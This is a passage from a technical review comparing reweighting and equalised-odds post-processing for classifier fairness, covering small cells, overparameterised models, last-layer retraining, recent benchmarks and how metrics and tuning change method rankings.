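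Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside, reasoning that when group and label are "reasonably well balanced", a sample gives very accurate estimates of the few numbers the method needs. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* makes the same simplification and describes it as common in fairness research. The simplification is reasonable for large cells but not for a cell of 20.

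Woodworth and colleagues point out that exact equality may not even be possible in a small sample. With two positives from one group and three from the other, the first group's TPR can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Without random decisions, the rates match only if the classifier accepts all of the positives or none. They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps in a sample differs from its true value by at most

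2 × √(ln(16/δ) / m),

where m is the expected number of people in the smallest cell. At 95% confidence, this margin is 11 points for a cell of 2,000, and the bound does not apply to cells of 40 or fewer. It is a cautious bound, since the standard error of a 70% TPR based on 2,000 positives is only one point.

Later methods build the uncertainty into the correction. Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, sort the scores of each group's positives and use them as candidate thresholds. If a threshold is the sixth-lowest of 20 scores, the share of the group's positives who would fall below it in the whole population follows a known probability distribution, whatever the scores look like. The method can therefore calculate the chance that any pair of thresholds leaves too large a TPR gap. It discards the pairs for which that chance is too high, then picks the remaining pair with the lowest estimated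 error. To keep the gap below α with probability 1 − δ, each group needs at least ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − α) positives. At 95% confidence, the minimum is:

| Largest TPR gap allowed | Positives needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 |
| 5 points | 72 |
| 2 points | 183 |
| 1 point | 368 |

These numbers ensure only that some pair of thresholds qualifies. At the minimum, the thresholds may be so high that they accept hardly anyone, so a useful classifier will generally need more data. In a test on 1,000 synthetic examples, Li and colleagues found that an earlier method of setting group thresholds produced a gap substantially larger than the limit it was supposed to enforce.

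*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) gives a similar guarantee for several fairness criteria by adding a safety margin. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data.

### Empty cells and intersecting groups

Neither baseline works properly when a cell is empty. If the training data contain no negatives from group B, the group's base rate is 100% whatever weight its positives receive, so reweighting cannot make group and label independent. Post-processing cannot estimate the group's FPR because there are no negatives to calculate it from. FairBatch stopped with an error on the biographies for a similar reason.

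Combining attributes quickly produces small cells. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups, or 80 cells with two labels, so a sample of 1,000 has an average of 12.5 people per cell. If a group makes up 1% of the population and 10% of its members are positive, about 37% of samples of this size will contain none of its positives.

With more groups, sampling error is also more likely to distort the correction. If 40 groups all have a real TPR of 70% and the sample contains 20 positives from each, the highest and lowest observed TPRs will typically be more than 40 points apart. Because all the groups must share one point, a chance error in one group's estimate can worsen the decisions for all the others.

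But ignoring intersections can hide serious failures. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) studied UrbanCars, an image dataset where both the background and an accompanying object are correlated with the class. A linear classifier they trained on features from CLIP, a large pretrained model, was 81% accurate overall. Its accuracy in the worst group was 69% when they grouped the images by background and 65% when they grouped them by object, but only 39% when they grouped them by both.

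### Capped weights, merged cells and tolerances

A developer can cap the largest weights. In the 18/72/8/2 example, capping inverse-frequency weights at 5 raises the effective sample size from 23% to 42% of the data and reduces the smallest cell's share of the total weight from 25% to 12%. Some correlation between group and label remains, because positives make up 71% of group B's weight and 50% of group A's.

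Merging small groups gives steadier estimates but treats their members alike. If a developer merges two groups with TPRs of 90% and 50%, a single flipping rule can equalise the two rates only by ignoring the classifier's predictions.

For post-processing, a tolerance like the one in Cruz and Hardt's package can prevent needless changes. In the example where the classifier accepted 12 of 20 positives, a tolerance of 10 points would have left every decision unchanged. A developer who needs to guarantee a maximum gap must instead require a smaller gap in the sample than is acceptable in use, to leave room for chance error. With very few people, no setting can both prevent needless changes and guarantee the maximum gap, so the developer needs more data.

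Woodworth and colleagues add that the tolerance should apply to error rates within cells, not to shares of the whole population. If a cell holds 2% of the population, misclassifying everyone in it affects only 2% of people, so a two-point tolerance on population shares would allow any error rate in that cell.

### Why weights lose influence

A large model can easily memorise 20 people, which causes a different problem for reweighting. Weights matter when a model cannot classify every training example correctly, because they influence which errors it makes. An overparameterised model has enough parameters to classify all of its training examples correctly, which leaves no training errors for the weights to shift between groups.

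Training usually continues after the last error has gone, because more confident predictions still reduce the loss. Suppose m measures how far an example is from the decision boundary, and s is the overall size of the model's coefficients, which grows during training. Once every example is on the right side, the weighted loss on this one is approximately

w × e^(−s × m) = e^(−s × (m − ln(w)/s)).

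The weight therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by ln(w)/s. For a weight of 12.5, this distance is 2.5 when s = 1, 0.25 when s = 10 and 0.025 when s = 100. As s grows without bound, the weight's effect disappears, and a linear model settles on the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training examples. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a formal account of this process in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

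### Experiments with large networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same thing happens in ordinary neural networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. Networks trained with different class weights also agreed on most individual images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

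When Byrd and Lipton removed some examples of one class, the network predicted the other class more often, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reached the same conclusion about weights. Both studies weighted whole classes and did not measure fairness between groups.

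Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, weighted the four cells instead, using inverse-frequency weights. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. The other was to classify the birds in Waterbirds. They varied the size of the model and recorded the error in whichever cell had the most:

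| Data set and model | Training error, worst cell | Test error, worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, largest networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models with no training errors | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Larger models had lower average error, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred them.

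Sagawa and colleagues explain the pattern by how much each solution requires the model to memorise. If most blond people in the data are women, a model can predict hair colour from signs of gender and memorise the few exceptions. Learning to recognise hair colour itself may leave more hard cases to memorise across the whole data set. In their simulations, when 90% of examples followed the misleading correlation, the worst cell's error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones, but large models did better than small ones when the cells were equal in size.

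Discarding data worked, although weighting had failed. Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA cell to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the images. A large network trained on these had a worst-cell error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, and the average was about the same as the small weighted network's. Removing common examples leaves fewer that a model relying on hair colour would have to memorise.

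*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses another mechanism. A large cell tends to contain more extreme examples because it has more examples, and these can determine a widest-margin boundary. The paper proves that making the cells equal in size reduces the worst cell's error when extreme values are common enough.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the methods on four data sets, including CelebA and Waterbirds, after tuning each one. Their version of reweighting drew examples from every cell equally often. They also measured performance with a weak penalty on large coefficients and no early stopping. This is the average accuracy in the worst cell:

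| Method | Tuned | Weak penalty, no early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Reweighting cells | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Subsampling cells | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% |

Without these controls, reweighting lost 12 points and ordinary training lost over 9, so most of reweighting's loss was not specific to weighting. Its lead over ordinary training shrank from 4.9 points to 2.3. Subsampling was also several times faster.

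The 224 Waterbirds images, 56 from each cell, were enough partly because the networks had already learned general visual features from a much larger collection. Idrissi and colleagues also suggest that the benchmarks may be too easy. A developer training a model from scratch is unlikely to get the same result from so few examples.

### Regularisation and early stopping

Because the shift is ln(w)/s, keeping s from growing too large should preserve the effect of the weights. Two ways to do this are to stop training early and to use L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to the loss.

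Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' influence. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not, probably because it does not limit the size of the coefficients. Batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, helped, for reasons they could not establish. The same weight can have a large effect under a strong penalty and almost none under a weak one, so a developer who relies on regularisation has to tune the two together.

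Many practical models are not trained long enough to reach the eventual behaviour that the theory describes. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers typically use three or four. Idrissi and colleagues point out that early-stopped reweighting also resembles subsampling, because the model has seen the rare examples many times but only some of the common ones.

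### Retraining the last layer

Another option is to freeze a trained network and refit only its last layer on held-out data. The last layer is a linear classifier with far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it usually cannot fit every example, and example weights affect the result again. Han and colleagues similarly trained a small classifier on frozen tweet representations, which may be one reason inverse-frequency weights worked well there.

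Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out which weight is best for a rare class in this setting. Let π be the rare class's share of the data and δ the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. For two bell-shaped classes and a squared loss, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ).

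The first term is the usual inverse-frequency ratio, and the second grows as data become scarce. If 20% of examples are in the rare class and there are five examples per feature, the usual ratio is 4 but the best weight is 7. Once there are 2.5 examples per feature or fewer, no weight equalises the error rates. Capping weights therefore has a drawback here, because large weights are least stable in the same situations where they matter most for the rare class.

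Weighting beats subsampling in this setting, the reverse of what Sagawa and colleagues found for large networks. With class centres four standard deviations apart and the same five examples per feature, the formulas give an error rate of 5.5% in both classes for the best weight and 9.1% for subsampling. Subsampling discards information that a small linear model could have used. Stromberg and colleagues found that the larger weights helped when they retrained on as few as 20 real images. To apply the formula, they had to estimate how many features the network really used, and the predicted weight was only approximately right.

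Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested how the composition of the held-out data affects retraining. Using the same four data sets as Idrissi and colleagues, they varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both the training and held-out sets from 0.05 to 1. Retraining clearly improved results only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and made them worse when it was less balanced. Earlier work had suggested that retraining helped the worst cell even when the two sets were equally unbalanced, but some earlier gains on Waterbirds came from using its standard validation set, which is better balanced than its training set.

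When Hill and colleagues trained the whole CelebA network with class weights, accuracy in the worst cell was very poor, but retraining the last layer with balanced classes brought it close to that of the best fully trained network. After ten times the usual amount of training, the last layer was still far from the widest-margin boundary, so training had not reached the point at which theory predicts that the weights stop mattering.

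These networks, ResNet-50 and BERT-Base, are small by current standards. The CLIP results from Mertia and colleagues show that features from larger pretrained models can still carry strong misleading correlations. Several recent methods try to remove such correlations by describing them in words. One of them, PRISM, reduced accuracy in the worst UrbanCars group from 39% to 3%, and reached only 18% when given the correct descriptions. The researchers did not report a test of reweighting, so it is unclear how much weighting the last layer would have helped.

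### Held-out data for post-processing

Reweighting and post-processing can both fail on a model that has memorised its training data. Post-processing fails if the developer fits the correction on the same data, because every group then has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero, and the linear program has nothing to correct. The large CelebA networks made no training errors in any cell but misclassified over 60% of blond men in the test images. With blond as the positive class, the men's TPR was therefore 100% on the training data, the same as the women's, but below 40% on the test images.

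The developer therefore needs separate data to fit the correction, as in the two-step methods of Woodworth and colleagues and *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020). Splitting the data leaves little for either step when cells are small. If a data set of 5,000 people has 100 in its smallest cell, holding out 20% leaves 80 for training and only 20 for estimating an error rate. The developer also needs a third sample to check the result, because exact post-processing brings the gap to zero on the data used to fit it, even if a gap remains on other data.

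The composition of the held-out set affects post-processing differently from last-layer retraining. In post-processing, sampling more people at random from a rare cell makes the TPR and FPR estimates more precise without changing their expected values. In a held-out sample of 1,000 with the 18/72/8/2 composition, an FPR of 20% in group B has a standard error of 9 points. With 250 people in every cell, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

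However, balancing the held-out set also changes the overall share of positives from 90% to 50%. In the earlier example, that would change the most accurate solution from accepting everyone to group B's point. A developer who balances the held-out set therefore needs to give the linear program the real share of positives, unless its objective does not depend on that share, as in AIF360.

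## Direct comparisons, and how metrics and tuning change the ranking

Sharma and colleagues ran reweighting and equalised-odds post-processing on the same deliberately damaged data. Two benchmarks from 2026 also include both methods. The results of one favour post-processing, while the other ranks each method only against others that act at the same stage.

### Private synthetic data

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested fairness methods on classifiers trained on synthetic records. An organisation that cannot share its real records can release synthetic ones with similar statistics. Differential privacy limits how much the release can reveal about any one person. Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is 1.05 at ε = 0.05 and 2.7 at ε = 1. A smaller ε therefore gives more privacy but requires more noise.

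Their main generator, AIM, repeatedly picks a few columns, counts how often each combination of values occurs and adds noise to the counts. It then fits a joint distribution to the noisy counts and draws new records from it. The same amount of noise distorts small counts more than large ones, so the rarest combinations are likely to be reproduced least accurately.

The benchmark covers 47,621 people from the Adult data, 5,050 defendants from COMPAS, 16,337 people from a census survey in Utah and 30,000 simulated people. Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained gradient boosting, random forests and logistic regression at 12 values of ε from 0.05 to 20, with 20 random seeds. They applied eight fairness methods from AIF360, including reweighting and the yes-or-no version of equalised-odds post-processing.

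In the main experiment, only the training records, 60% of the data, were synthetic. Another 20% was real data used to fit the post-processing rules, and the last 20% was a real test set. Post-processing therefore had real labelled data that reweighting did not, and the privacy guarantee did not cover the people in that data. Angelozzi and Arcolezi then repeated the experiment using synthetic data to fit the rules as well. The ranking stayed the same, although the change had a larger effect when ε was below 1. Access to real records therefore cannot fully explain the advantage of post-processing. But post-processing still used the fitting data, 20% of the total, which reweighting did not use.

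Reweighting reliably narrowed the gap in positive-prediction rates, at some cost in accuracy, but did little for the TPR gap. Equalised-odds post-processing narrowed both and usually stayed close to the accuracy of the uncorrected classifier. Reject option classification, which changes decisions near the boundary, did about as well or better. The results for individual methods appear only as charts, and the printed figures pool several methods:

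| Comparison on AIM data | Average difference | Share of pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, with a fairness method and without | −11.9 points | 72.6% |
| Positive-prediction gap, with and without | −8.8 points | 74.4% |
| Accuracy gap between groups, with and without | +2.0 points | 40.0% |
| Combined score, post-processing and pre-processing | −0.020 | 72.8% |
| Combined score, post-processing and in-processing | −0.029 | 79.2% |

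The combined score is

√(½ × (1 − u)² + ½ × gap²),

where u is either accuracy or the F1 score (the harmonic mean of TPR and the share of positive predictions that are right), and the gap is in either TPR or positive-prediction rates. Lower is better. At 85% accuracy, a fall of 0.02 is equivalent to narrowing a gap from 10 points to about 2.5, so the advantage is not trivial.

Each comparison uses the better score of equalised odds and reject option classification for post-processing, and the best score of reweighting and two other methods for pre-processing, so the result does not directly show that equalised odds beats reweighting. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because each trained classifier can enter four times, once for every pairing of u and gap.

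The simulated data come closest to testing changes in composition. Angelozzi and Arcolezi generated six versions, with imbalance, historical bias or measurement bias. Equalised-odds post-processing corrected the gaps about as well as reject option classification but usually lost more accuracy. Reweighting's performance varied more with the type of bias and the classifier. However, each test set came from the same biased version as its training set.

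The choice of generator also mattered. Classifiers trained on data from another generator, MST, remained well below the accuracy of those trained on real data, even at high ε. Reweighting still narrowed the positive-prediction gap with MST data, but on the Adult dataset it could widen the TPR gap. Angelozzi and Arcolezi did not measure FPR gaps, so their benchmark does not show whether equalised-odds post-processing achieved equalised odds.

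### Health data with different compositions

Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026), in *FAIR-CARE*, compared 12 methods on seven health data sets. Some data sets have more than one group attribute, so there are 11 combinations of data set and attribute. They used six classifiers, from logistic regression to boosted trees, and 11 fairness measures. They counted a measure as satisfied if the groups differed by less than 0.15.

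They sorted the 11 combinations by whether the class ratio, the group sizes and the "joint" distribution of group and label lay between 40% and 60%. Five combinations were skewed in every respect, five had balanced group sizes only, and one had a balanced class ratio and joint distribution. The "joint" figures are in fact rates within each group. In the data on diabetes in women, for instance, the younger group makes up 35% of the sample, so young women without diabetes cannot be the listed 85% of the whole. Read as rates within groups, the figures give the base rates, and from them the Kamiran–Calders weights:

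| Data and groups | Category | Base rates, advantaged and disadvantaged group | Weights on their positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in women, by age | Skewed | 43%, 15% | 0.77, 2.2 |
| Sepsis, by age | Skewed | 7%, 2% | 0.57, 2.0 |
| Alzheimer's disease, by sex | Group sizes balanced | 36%, 34% | 0.97, 1.03 |
| Diabetes in US hospitals, by race | Class ratio and joint distribution balanced | 43%, 41% | 0.99, 1.04 |

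In seven of the 11 combinations, the base rates differ by three points or less, so reweighting has almost nothing to correct. It ranked third of five pre-processing methods on both the skewed data and the data with balanced group sizes. It ranked first on the US hospital data, where its weights are all close to 1 and left the data almost unchanged, but ordinary classifiers already satisfied at least nine of the 11 measures there.

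AIF360's equalised-odds method ranked first of four post-processing methods on both of the less balanced categories. On AIDS data grouped by race, it raised the number of satisfied measures from five to ten and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 84.4%. On the Alzheimer's data, it lowered accuracy by only one point. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer ranked lower on the less balanced data but first on the US hospital data. ThresholdOptimizer can enforce criteria other than equalised odds, so the difference in ranking may reflect the criterion as well as the implementation.

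The equalised-odds method also had the worst failure, a 70-point drop in accuracy. One possible cause is a classifier that predicts negative for everyone because the disease is rare. Both groups' parallelograms then shrink to the diagonal, where AIF360's objective, FPR minus TPR, is zero for every rule. A rule that predicts positive for everyone therefore scores the same as the original classifier, although in the stroke data it would be right only 5% of the time.

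The method also often stopped with a division by zero when a group was under-represented, as in the sepsis data. Those data have 878 patients and about 35 deaths, so each of five test folds would hold about seven deaths across both groups. Criscuolo and colleagues reduced the number of folds until the error disappeared.

The rankings do not show whether reweighting or post-processing is better, because they compare methods only within a stage, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The count of satisfied measures also favours methods aimed at error rates, because it treats equal TPRs, equal FPRs and equalised odds as three measures and demographic parity as one.

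Tuning also affected the ranking. Learned fair representations, a method that re-encodes the features to hide group membership, performed extremely badly at first. Criscuolo and colleagues then gave it a balanced subset of about 1,000 people, kept only the most relevant features and repeatedly adjusted its main setting. After these changes, it ranked first among pre-processing methods for accuracy. Most other methods ran with their default settings, so its lead partly reflects this extra tuning.

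### Benchmarks that leave out a baseline

Three other projects are useful for designing a comparison, although they do not settle this one. Han, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *FFB*, ran 45,079 experiments on 14 data sets but tested only methods that act during training, so neither baseline appears. They first checked how unfair ordinary training was, using ten runs per data set. The results for four of them, in percentage points, were:

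| Data and groups | Demographic-parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, employment, by gender | 0.6 | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| Census survey, moving house, by gender | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| KDD Census income, by gender | 3.6 | 0.8 | 15.0 |
| German credit, by gender | 7.4 | 2.7 | 14.5 |

Fairness methods can make little difference on the data about moving house, because there is almost no gap to reduce. The employment data look equally fair by demographic parity, and the benchmark advises against using them to study fairness by gender, but their equalised-odds gap is almost 11 points. For German credit, the equalised-odds gap had a standard deviation of 11.6 points across the ten runs, so a ranking from one random split would be unreliable.

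The benchmark also found that five papers reported accuracies from about 68% to 85% on the Adult data. The figures vary partly because the papers prepared and split the data differently, so a reader cannot rank two methods by comparing figures from different papers.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) compared ten methods in *ABCFair*, including Cruz and Hardt's error-parity tool but not Kamiran–Calders weights. The method closest to reweighting was prevalence sampling, which over- or under-samples groups. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias Begins with Data* that the choice of data sets is too narrow and often arbitrary. Their FairGround corpus provides 44 annotated tables and a Python package for processing them consistently.

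### When a constant prediction wins

Suppose a classifier has an FPR of 10% in both groups and TPRs of 95% and 85%, averaging 90%. It is right 90% of the time whatever the class ratio. If 90% of cases are positive, predicting positive for everyone is also right 90% of the time, and it satisfies both equalised odds and demographic parity. On Angelozzi and Arcolezi's combined score, using accuracy and the TPR gap, the constant prediction wins:

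| Positives overall | Score of the classifier | Score of predicting positive for everyone | Balanced accuracy, classifier and constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 90%, 50% |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 90%, 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 90%, 50% |

The ranking changes when about 86% of cases are positive, although the classifier has not changed. A benchmark that varied the class ratio and reported only this score could make a post-processing rule that has collapsed to a constant prediction look robust. Balanced accuracy would reveal the collapse because it gives the two classes equal weight, but F1 would not, because always predicting the positive class gives an F1 of 0.95 when 90% of cases are positive.

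Real data come close to this. In the KDD Census data, one class is almost 15 times as common as the other, so a model that always predicts the more common class is right about 94% of the time. Ordinary training reached 95% accuracy.

Accuracy can also hide errors on the rare class. In the FAIR-CARE experiments, optimised pre-processing, which edits features and labels, ranked first for fairness among the pre-processing methods on the skewed data. On data from heart-attack patients, 8% of whom died, it lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 94.6%, but the share of deaths that the classifier predicted fell from 96% to 36%.

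Measuring performance by accuracy can make a fairness correction look worse than it is. On the Adult data, Angelozzi and Arcolezi's logistic regression was accurate but missed many high earners. Several fairness methods found more of them but also produced more false positives. Accuracy fell, but most of the apparent loss disappeared when they used the F1 score instead.

### Demographic parity or equalised odds

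When base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds still has a demographic-parity gap, equal to the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). With the Adult base rates of 31% for men and 12% for women, and a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10% in both groups, the gap is 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 points. A benchmark based on demographic parity would count this gap as unfairness, even though post-processing had equalised the error rates as intended. If post-processing had instead left both groups with a TPR of 40%, the gap would be 5.7 points, but only because the classifier was worse at recognising high earners. This may explain part of the narrowing of the gap in positive-prediction rates that Angelozzi and Arcolezi found after equalised-odds post-processing.

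Reweighting has the opposite problem, because a benchmark that uses only TPR gaps judges it on something it was not designed to equalise.

The ranking of other methods also changes between studies. Reject option classification was among the best methods for Angelozzi and Arcolezi, but Ghosh and colleagues found it among the least fair. The two studies used different data sets and different measures. Ghosh and colleagues averaged signed TPR and FPR differences, while Angelozzi and Arcolezi used TPR and positive-prediction gaps.

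Even the arithmetic matters. Criscuolo and colleagues calculated each measure both by subtracting the groups' rates and by dividing them. They turned a ratio v into (v − 1)/(v + 1), so that equal rates give zero, and used 0.15 as the limit for both:

| Rates in the two groups | Difference | Converted ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 0.02 | 0.33 | Fair by subtraction only |
| 70% and 90% | 0.20 | 0.13 | Fair by division only |

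(The signs are left out.) Division is stricter than subtraction when rates are low, as positive-prediction rates usually are when positives are rare. On the data with balanced group sizes, reweighting was the best pre-processing method for equalised odds measured by division, but learned fair representations was best when measured by subtraction.

### Equal rates by chance

Composition also affects how easily a classifier appears fair. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* generated all of the more than 553 million possible sets of results for 56 people in two groups and treated each set as equally likely. When positives were rare, the two groups' TPRs were much more likely to match exactly.

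Two groups' TPRs are more likely to match exactly when each group has few positives, because each rate can then take few values. With one positive per group, each TPR is either 0% or 100%, and under the paper's assumption the two match half of the time. With 14 positives per group, each TPR has 15 possible values, and the two match one time in 15. FPRs likewise match more often when negatives are rare. By contrast, the chance of exactly equal accuracy or positive-prediction rates stayed almost constant across class ratios.

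Real classifiers do not produce every result equally often, and a sample as small as 56 people exaggerates exact matches. The paper therefore also reports tests of six kinds of classifier trained on samples of about 1,100 people from the Adult data. Either the share of positives or the share of one group varied from 1% to 99%, while the other stayed at 50%. Over 50 random splits, the FPR gap was unstable when negatives were rare and the TPR gap was unstable when positives were rare, but changing the group sizes had little effect. With 1% positives, a test set would have held only about four of them, so much of the instability comes from small counts and a larger test set would reduce it.

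The paper's results imply that a comparison across class ratios should keep enough people in every test cell, although the paper did not test any method for improving fairness. With too few people in a cell, a method may seem to become fairer or less stable when only the measurement has changed.

### When the test set shares the bias

Most benchmarks test classifiers on data from the same source as the training data, so the test labels can have the same bias as the training labels. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group B are positive, but the records list 20 of those 50 as negative. A classifier that accepts exactly the 50 positive people is right about everyone but scores 80% against the records. One that copies the records accepts only 30 people and scores 100%, although its real accuracy is 80%. A benchmark that used these records as test labels would rank the two classifiers in the wrong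 order.

Defrance and colleagues point out that the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy can arise this way. To avoid it, they used data on 856 school students, with people's biased guesses about how the students would do as training labels and the students' actual results as test labels. Such data sets are rare and usually small, and the actual results may still reflect some bias, so they also tested methods on five large census tasks with ordinary labels.

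The mix of people in the test set can also favour one method. In the tweet experiments, the test set had four equal cells, which favoured inverse-frequency weights. Testing on equal cells shows how well a classifier serves each one, while testing on a natural mix shows this for the people it will be used on.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt identify two further problems with earlier comparisons. The first is that researchers usually make post-processing equalise error rates exactly, while other methods leave a gap. In the earlier worked example, group A has an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 80%, and group B has 20% and 70%. If the groups are the same size and 40% of each is positive, the best accuracy depends on how large a gap is allowed:

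| Largest TPR or FPR gap allowed | Accuracy in group A | Accuracy in group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 86% | 76% | 81% |
| 5 points | 81% | 76% | 78.5% |
| None | 76% | 76% | 76% |

When post-processing is relaxed to allow a gap of 5 points, it is half a point more accurate than a rival method with the same gap and an accuracy of 78%. The rival would seem to be two points more accurate if it were compared with exact post-processing, which allows no gap.

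The second problem is that the methods often start from different models. A fairness method built on gradient boosting may beat a post-processed logistic regression only because boosting predicts better. Cruz and Hardt address this with unprocessing, which takes the scores of any classifier, including one trained with a fairness method, and chooses the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy those scores allow, with no limit on unfairness. A researcher can then post-process the same scores to any chosen gap and compare methods at the same gap.

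For each data set, Cruz and Hardt combined four ordinary learning algorithms with five fairness methods, which gave 20 pairings, including the algorithms on their own. They trained each pairing with 50 random settings, making 1,000 models. Using validation data, they unprocessed all the models, picked the most accurate without regard to fairness, and post-processed it to a range of gaps in steps of one point. They then compared it on test data with all 1,000 original models. As described earlier, the post-processed model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within the margin of error. This held in all 11 experiments, on six data sets with between 49,000 and 2.3 million people.

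Fairness methods in training can still be useful. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model had been trained with one. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to these methods finding more accurate scores, which post-processing could then use. However, training with some of them took ten times as long as training the ordinary model.

Cruz and Hardt did not test Kamiran–Calders weights. But when reweighting only shifts each group's log-odds by a constant, as described earlier, unprocessing removes the shift exactly. So post-processing should be at least as accurate as reweighting for the same TPR and FPR gaps, given enough data to choose the thresholds. This argument does not hold if the model is too simple to learn the true probabilities or if developers cannot use group membership at prediction time.

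The experiments also do not test changes in composition. Cruz and Hardt split each main data set at random, so the training, validation and test data had the same mix of cells on average, and they treated the recorded labels as correct. If the test population had different base rates, the thresholds chosen on validation data might no longer be the most accurate. If the labels were biased, unprocessing would favour the model that best reproduced the bias. Their result is strong evidence for post-processing on large tabular data sets when the developer's data match the population the model is used on, but it does not show that the ranking holds when they differ.

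### What to report when composition varies

A comparison across compositions should give the number of people in every cell of the training data, the data used to fit the correction, and the test data. A label such as "skewed" is too vague, because it could describe a 28-point difference in base rates or a 3-point one. The comparison should also give the weighting formula and the version and objective of the post-processing method. It should say whether the researchers retrained the classifier, refitted the post-processing rule or kept both fixed when the composition changed, because the stability of equalised odds under a change in base rates applies only to a fixed classifier and rule.

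A comparison should report at least the TPR, FPR and positive-prediction rate for each group, with their spread over repeated splits. Readers can then calculate the main gaps and see whether one group gained or the other lost. The comparison should also report accuracy and balanced accuracy next to those of the best constant prediction.

To rank reweighting against post-processing, researchers should use the same learning algorithm, give both methods the same total amount of data and the same chance to tune, and compare accuracy at several fixed fairness gaps. They should also say where the test labels came from. If the training labels are suspect, at least part of the test set needs labels from a better source, such as the actual results in the school data.
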